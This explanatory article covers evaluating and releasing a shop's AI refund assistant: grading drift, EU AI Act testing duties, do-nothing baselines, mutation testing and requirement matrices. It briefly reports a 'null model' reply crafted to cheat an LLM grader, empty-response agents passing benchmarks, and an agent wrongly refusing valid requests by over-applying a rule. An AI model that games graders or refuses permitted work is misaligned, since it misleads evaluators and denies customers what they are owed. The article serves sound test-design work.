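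So teams can still write requirements first, but criteria drift means they will have to revise them. Even researchers who favor drawing criteria from examples end up with rules. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool that helps people work out scoring criteria by comparing outputs that deserve different scores. The paper argues that finding criteria this way isn't enough for scoring, because the criteria also have to form rules that cover every input.

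Revising the grading rules can raise a score without any change to the product. Suppose the new version of the assistant fails 12 tasks, and the team then decides that eight of those failures were acceptable. Sometimes the team will be right, since graders make mistakes, but it should then regrade the old version under the new rule too, so that the two scores can be compared.

People's standards can also change without anyone rewriting a rule. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation (2025)* describes a way to measure this in ratings of research ideas. The same people rated a set of control ideas on two occasions, and the researchers subtracted the change in each person's control ratings from that person's later ratings of new ideas. The shop could do something similar by including a few old transcripts in every grading session. If reviewers now fail replies they passed in the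 spring, a lower score may not mean the assistant has got worse.

### What the law and official guidance ask

The EU's AI Act will require companies to write some requirements first for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 9, companies must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A general reasoning score would hardly satisfy this rule on its own, and neither would a pass mark chosen after the results came in.

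The rule seems to allow teams to learn from failures. The Act lets companies test throughout development, as long as they also test before the system goes on the market. A team could presumably read conversations from a prototype, revise its metrics and thresholds, put the final versions in writing, and then run the required pre-market test.

These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The risk-management duties, including the testing rule, are unchanged for the Annex III uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the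 Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment mostly delayed them.

A refund assistant is almost certainly not a high-risk system, so the shop won't have to follow Article 9. But the shop does have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, because that part of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. This is a sixth requirement, which the shop can write down and test before reading any conversations.

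In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluation sets no pass marks and lets organisations choose their tests. But an organisation has to know its objective before it can judge whether a benchmark will meet it.

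## Experiments a team can run on its own suite

A team can check for both faults without outside data. It makes a change to the system that should affect the score, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the suite. If the team swaps in a clearly worse assistant and the score doesn't change, the suite is at fault.

### Running the model without the product

In one experiment, the shop runs the same tasks twice with the same model and grader, once with its instructions, policy page and tools (the full assistant) and once without them (the bare model). Suppose the full assistant scores 94% on the shop's first suite, the 200 general customer-service questions, and the bare model scores 93% (invented figures). Nearly all of the score then comes from the model, and any other company's product built on that model would score about the same.

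Removing everything at once, though, causes failures even on tasks that test none of the shop's rules. Without the refund tool, no model can pay a refund, so every task that requires a payment will fail. Removing only the instructions is more informative, because the assistant can still pay refunds but no longer has the shop's rules on when not to.

This comparison is standard advice for skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Agent Skills, a website about writing them, recommends running every test case with and without the skill. If the team is improving an existing skill, it can compare the new version with the previous one instead. A check that passes in both runs inflates the score without measuring what the skill contributes, so the site advises removing or replacing it. A check that fails in both runs may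 be broken or too hard.

A product team shouldn't follow the advice about removal exactly. If the bare model already asks for proof of identity before a refund, a test of that behaviour doesn't measure the effect of the shop's instructions. But the test still belongs in the regression set, because the shop requires the behaviour and the next model may not do it by default.

*SkillsBench* (2026) applies the method to 87 tasks, with three trials of each task under each condition. Besides the plain difference, it reports how much of the remaining room for improvement the skills close:

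g = (score with − score without) / (1 − score without).

On the shop's first suite, the product gains one of the seven points available above the bare model's score, so g is 14%. If the bare model scored 30% and the product 90% on a better suite, g would be 86%. When the bare model already scores near the top, g is unreliable because a point or two of noise changes it a great deal.

SkillsBench screened its tasks for measurable gains from skills, according to *MedSkill-E²* (2026). This is a good way to find tasks that depend on a skill, but the average gain on those tasks will exaggerate the gain in ordinary work. SkillsBench also leaves agents to find the skills themselves and records how often they do, because an unopened skill can't make a difference. Before concluding that the policy page has no effect, the shop should likewise check the transcripts to confirm that its assistant looked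 at the page.

### Systems that ought to fail

A system that gives everyone the same reply and never uses a tool should score near zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Some of the tasks involve a request the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

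The size of the problem depends on the tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes only 5 of 115 tasks in the retail part of τ-bench. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark of tool use, reports that a do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks.

If the shop's grader reads only the payment records, an assistant that refuses everyone will pass every impostor case. The shop should keep those cases, but it also needs cases with honest customers and a separate score for each group. A single average can also make an assistant that pays everyone look good. If 160 of 200 claims are valid, that assistant scores 80%. Averaging its 100% on valid claims with its 0% on invalid ones gives 50%, the same as for an assistant that refuses everyone.

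Apache Magpie's *Lesson 8 — Eval-driven development*, a training page for people who write skills, includes a suite with this fault. Its four cases cover different kinds of software issue, but the expected confidence is "low" in all of them, so a broken model that always answers "low" gets that field right.

Model graders need the check too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same response to every question. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model picks the better of two answers. That response was designed to cheat the grader, and a constant response not designed for this would do much worse. Still, a release shouldn't depend only on scores from a grader that can be so wrong.

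To find out whether a suite is too easy, a team can run it with an older or weaker model in the same product. If the score barely drops, the suite is unlikely to distinguish between two good models. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested several leading agents and discarded any category in which every agent passed every task. It allowed easy tasks in the other categories, which seems sensible because a category needs some ordinary cases.

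A large gap between an old model and a new one doesn't show that the suite fits the product, because research-level mathematics problems would also produce a large gap. A small gap doesn't always mean the tests are too easy, because the software around the models can also affect their scores. On CORE-Bench, an older Claude model beat a newer one until the researchers changed that software.

### Planting a defect

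Neither of those comparisons shows whether the suite tests a particular requirement. For that, the shop can break the requirement on purpose and see whether any test fails. Software engineers call this mutation testing and have used it since the 1970s. They make copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". Each copy is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The suite's mutation score is

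killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves just like the original, so no test could kill it.

A team can mutate an AI product's instructions, documents and tools. The shop might delete the sentence about checking identity, change $100 to $1,000 or remove the policy page. Its first suite would probably kill none of these mutants. A model sometimes fails a task by chance, so a single failure isn't enough to count as a kill, and the shop should run each test several times on both the original and the mutant.

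A mutant can also survive because deleting an instruction didn't change the assistant's behavior. Removing the $100 limit may not cause overpayments if the refund tool also enforces it, and a careful model may check identity without being told. In the second case, the shop can reverse the instruction instead of deleting it, telling the assistant to skip identity checks. If the assistant then pays impostors and no test fails, the suite doesn't cover the requirement.

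Anthropic's online academy gives an example set at an insurer. A coding agent's standing instructions include a line against logging the content of requests and responses, which may include personal data. Somebody shortening the instructions deletes that line, thinking this is safe because a script already keeps tagged personal fields out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and telephone number. The script misses it because nobody tagged that field. Of the test's five checks, only the one for logged responses fails, and that failure blocks the change.

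The example is made up, but several recent studies have planted defects in working agents. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour. A suite modelled on a developer's quick checks killed 72% of the mutants that changed how the agents used tools or passed work to one another, while a suite modelled on ordinary task-success benchmarks killed 56%.

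Both suites did worse on mutants that let an agent use a forbidden tool, killing 56% and 50%. When the researchers cleared an agent's instructions, the suites killed only 38% and 32% of the mutants that changed the outcome or the steps taken. They killed even fewer of the detectable mutants that deleted a restriction on a tool, 28% and 20%, but this is less worrying because the agent still couldn't use the tool. A suite with a test for every agent, tool, handoff and restriction killed every mutant, but only because the researchers left out those it couldn't kill. The weaker suites were also simple imitations of common practice, so the percentages don't describe real companies' tests.

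In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in two simulated agents by reversing eight passages in an airline agent's policy and eight in a retail agent's. They then tried three test suites that models had written after exploring the original agents in conversation. The best suite detected all eight airline faults but only four of the retail ones. All three suites missed a changed rule about authenticating customers who give a user ID. A shop that let a model write its tests could easily end up with no working test of its identity check.

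Cruder defects are much easier to catch. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) removed key safety constraints from the instructions of a system that sorts support tickets. The share of replies that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the release check rejected the change. The shop should plant small defects as well, because an engineer is more likely to delete one sentence than a whole set of rules.

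### How an average hides a broken rule

Even a failing test may have little effect on a suite's overall pass rate. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested suites on an airline agent with seven planted defects. A defect counted as detected if the suite's pass rate fell by more than ten points and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The 50 human-written tasks detected none of the defects, and 90 model-written tasks detected one.

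One defect removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations. The three hand-written tasks that required the tool and had passed before now failed. But a net five more of the other tasks passed, so the total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50.

Yadav gives a simple limit on how far a defect can lower the score. If a suite has N tasks, and b of those that the defect affects passed before, the largest possible drop is

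b / N.

If ten of the shop's 200 tasks test the identity check and the current version passes them all, a new version that pays every impostor loses at most five percentage points on those tasks. The shop can calculate this maximum loss for each requirement before it plants anything.

Scoring each requirement separately solves much of this problem. On the 12 model-written tasks that involved the missing tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points. However, results from small groups are noisy. When Yadav repeated the relevant hand-written tasks, two of the three that had originally passed never passed again, even with the tool in place. Yadav also chose this way of scoring after seeing the first results and tried only one example of most kinds of defect, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

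Two other defects had effects a team might not expect. Deleting a rule about cancellations within 24 hours improved the results on related tasks, because the agent had been applying the rule too widely and refusing valid requests. The second defect made the agent transfer every customer to a person. Checks of the final database barely detected this, since the right outcome in many tasks was no change, but a model that read the transcripts marked far more of the conversations as failures. A shop that checked only payment records could release an assistant that never handled a refund itself.

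### Testing both directions

For each rule, a suite needs both cases that call for some behaviour and cases that don't. If every customer in a suite is an impostor, an assistant that refuses everybody gets the same score as a careful one. Lin and colleagues found that the suites from the two main methods they compared included both kinds of case for fewer than a quarter of the rules they covered.

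When Anthropic added web search to Claude.ai, its evals included questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A model that searched every time would score 100% on the first kind alone, but only 50% on an equal mix of the two. Anthropic revised both the instructions and the evals many times to find the right balance between searching too often and too rarely, and it still adds cases as new problems come up.

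*Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) recommends the same for skills. Its example is a skill that creates a small demonstration website. One of the test prompts asks for new styling on an existing site, a similar request that the agent should handle without using the skill.

### A requirement matrix for the refund assistant

The shop can now rebuild its suite from its requirements. Software engineers call this requirement-based testing, and *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes tracking which test belongs to which requirement as a central difficulty. A requirement matrix keeps those links in one table. Tools can help with a first draft. *PromptPex* (2025), for example, extracts the rules from a product's instructions and writes tests for each rule and for its opposite. A person still has to add any requirement the instructions leave out.

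Here is a possible matrix for the shop:

| Requirement | Task | Grader | Case where the behaviour should not occur | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before any refund | An impostor who knows the order number asks for $60 | Code compares the payment record with the log of identity checks | Somebody asks how long refunds take, and the assistant should not ask for identification | No impostor paid in 300 cases; at most 5 needless identity checks in 100 enquiries |
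| Refund at most $100 and pass larger claims to a person | A verified customer has a valid claim for $140 | Code reads the payments and transfers | A valid $60 claim, which the assistant should pay itself | No overpayment; at least 95 of 100 claims handled correctly, half of them above the limit |
| State only what is on the policy page | A customer asks about opened perfume, which the page doesn't mention | A model compares the reply with the page, and a person checks a sample | The page does answer the question, so the assistant should not claim ignorance | At least 95 of 100 replies correct, half of each kind |
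| Finish within ten turns | A customer gives the details of a broken kettle one at a time | Code counts turns and checks that the claim is settled | A customer has a second broken item, and the assistant should not finish after the first | At least 95 of 100 conversations settled in time, half of each kind |
| Treat the same case the same way | The same claim arrives five times, 29 days after purchase | Code compares the outcomes | An otherwise identical claim arrives after 31 days, when the limit is 30 | In at least 23 of 25 such pairs, each claim gets the right outcome all five times |

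The last condition, like pass^k, requires the outcome to be right every time, not just consistent. The 31-day claims catch an assistant that gives everyone the same answer.

The figure of 300 impostors comes from the 3/n rule. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of impostors get through, the shop needs about 300 passes with no failures (299, to be exact). The 300 attempts have to be different, not a few stories reworded. A good version can still fail this condition. An assistant that pays one impostor in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of getting through all 300 cases without a mistake.

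The shop should plant defects again before relying on the matrix. An instruction to skip identity checks should cause a failure on the first condition in the table, and an instruction to demand identification from everyone should cause needless checks. If the expected test passes and a different one fails, the shop has probably misunderstood what one of them measures.

### A release decision

Suppose an engineer shortens the assistant's instructions to speed up conversations and accidentally deletes the sentence about identity. All the figures in this example are invented. On the first suite, the current version passes 188 of the 200 general questions and the new one passes 191. The shop's old rule is to release any version that scores at least as high as the last, so the shop approves an assistant that pays refunds without checking identity.

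Adding a few impostors to the old suite might not be enough. If the team added ten, and the current version passed them all while the new one failed them all, the current version would score 198 out of 210 (94.3%) and the new one 191 (91.0%). A manager who regarded a three-point drop as noise could still approve the release.

The new suite gives a clearer result:

| Measure | Required | Current version | New version |
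|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors paid, of 300 | 0 | 0 | **214** |
| Needless identity checks, of 100 | at most 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Refunds over $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims handled correctly around the $100 limit, of 100 | at least 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Policy questions answered correctly, of 100 | at least 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Conversations settled within ten turns, of 100 | at least 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Pairs of claims treated correctly, of 25 | at least 23 | 23 | 24 |

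The new version does at least as well as the current one on every other measure, partly because skipping the identity check saves time. The shop still blocks the new version, because a version must meet every condition and gains elsewhere can't make up for paying an impostor.

A rule with many conditions will also block some good versions by chance. Four of the measures allow up to five failures in 100. If a version's true failure rate is 4% on each, it will fail any given one about 20% of the time and at least one of the four about 60% of the time.

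*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that could easily be chance. If 93 of 100 conversations finish in time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. That includes the required 95%, so the shop would run more conversations before deciding. It should fix the number of extra conversations beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false pass more likely. A version that has paid 214 impostors would fail even if it finished every conversation in time.

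### Moving tasks from the hard set

The shop can use the matrix to decide whether a version is fit for release. To decide which of two acceptable versions is better, it still needs a set of hard tasks, perhaps with ambiguous claims and customers who contradict themselves. As the assistant improves, some of these tasks become easy and should move to the regression set.

One good run isn't enough reason to move a task into the regression set. If the set has 100 tasks and each fails 2% of the time, at least one will fail in 87% of runs, and the team will soon learn to ignore failures. The shop could wait until two successive versions of the assistant have each passed a task 15 times out of 15. A task with a failure rate of nearly 10% could still pass all 30 times, but the rule would keep out tasks that the assistant passes only two times in three.

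Requiring a task to fail at least two of three trials before it counts as broken would reduce false alarms from 87% of runs to about 11%. The shop shouldn't apply this rule to impostor cases, because one wrong payment in three is a serious failure. Those cases should be among the release conditions from the start, however hard they are.

Moving a task out also shrinks the hard set. When cases no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones, Anthropic's academy advises replacing them with new cases found by monitoring the product in use.

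### Costs and limits

The matrix requires 950 conversations for each version. Yadav's 1,420 simulated conversations and their grading cost $4.71 with a cheap model, and at that rate the shop's suite would cost about $3 to run. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for each run of a complex agent on a leading model, which would make the total $4,750 to $14,250. Refund conversations are short, so the shop's cost should be much nearer the lower figure.

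People's time will probably cost more. A model can draft 300 impostors, but somebody has to confirm that each one should be turned away, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. The shop could start with far fewer everyday cases. Kundel and Chua suggest 10 to 20 prompts for a single skill, which is enough to reveal large faults early but far too few to show a failure rate below 1%.

The shop can also overfit its suite, and planted defects don't prevent this. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes a testing tool that passed all of its own checks in three successive versions, the last with 62 out of 62, even though those versions contained nine defects between them. Its makers later turned those defects into 16 mutants. The checks missed three of the mutants until the makers wrote new checks aimed at them, so the paper does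 not treat the final clean result as a measure of how well the checks would find other faults. The shop should have one person plant defects and another write the tests, and hide some of both from the engineers.

A matrix also cannot cover a requirement that nobody wrote down. Agent Skills notes that checks catch only what somebody thought to check for, and recommends that a person also read the outputs. Some gaps will appear only during that reading, because people revise their criteria as they grade. For example, the shop might find that the assistant correctly turns away an impostor but tells him which answer was wrong.

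Other gaps will appear only after release, so the shop also needs monitoring. Anthropic points out that live monitoring shows what users really do, but that problems reach those users first and there is often no known right answer to grade against. Part of the identity requirement does have a known answer, so the code that grades the impostor tests can also check each day's real refunds against the log of identity checks. It won't catch an impostor who passed the check with stolen details, and the shop may learn of that fraud only from the real customer.

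Anthropic's academy recommends turning every incident into a permanent test, and comparing how many faults the tests catch before release with how many are found afterwards. If the shop's suite caught eight faults in a year and customers found another four, it caught two thirds of the known faults. This fraction is better evidence about the suite than a mutation score, because the faults were real. It is probably too high, though, since some customers who are wrongly refused a refund never complain.
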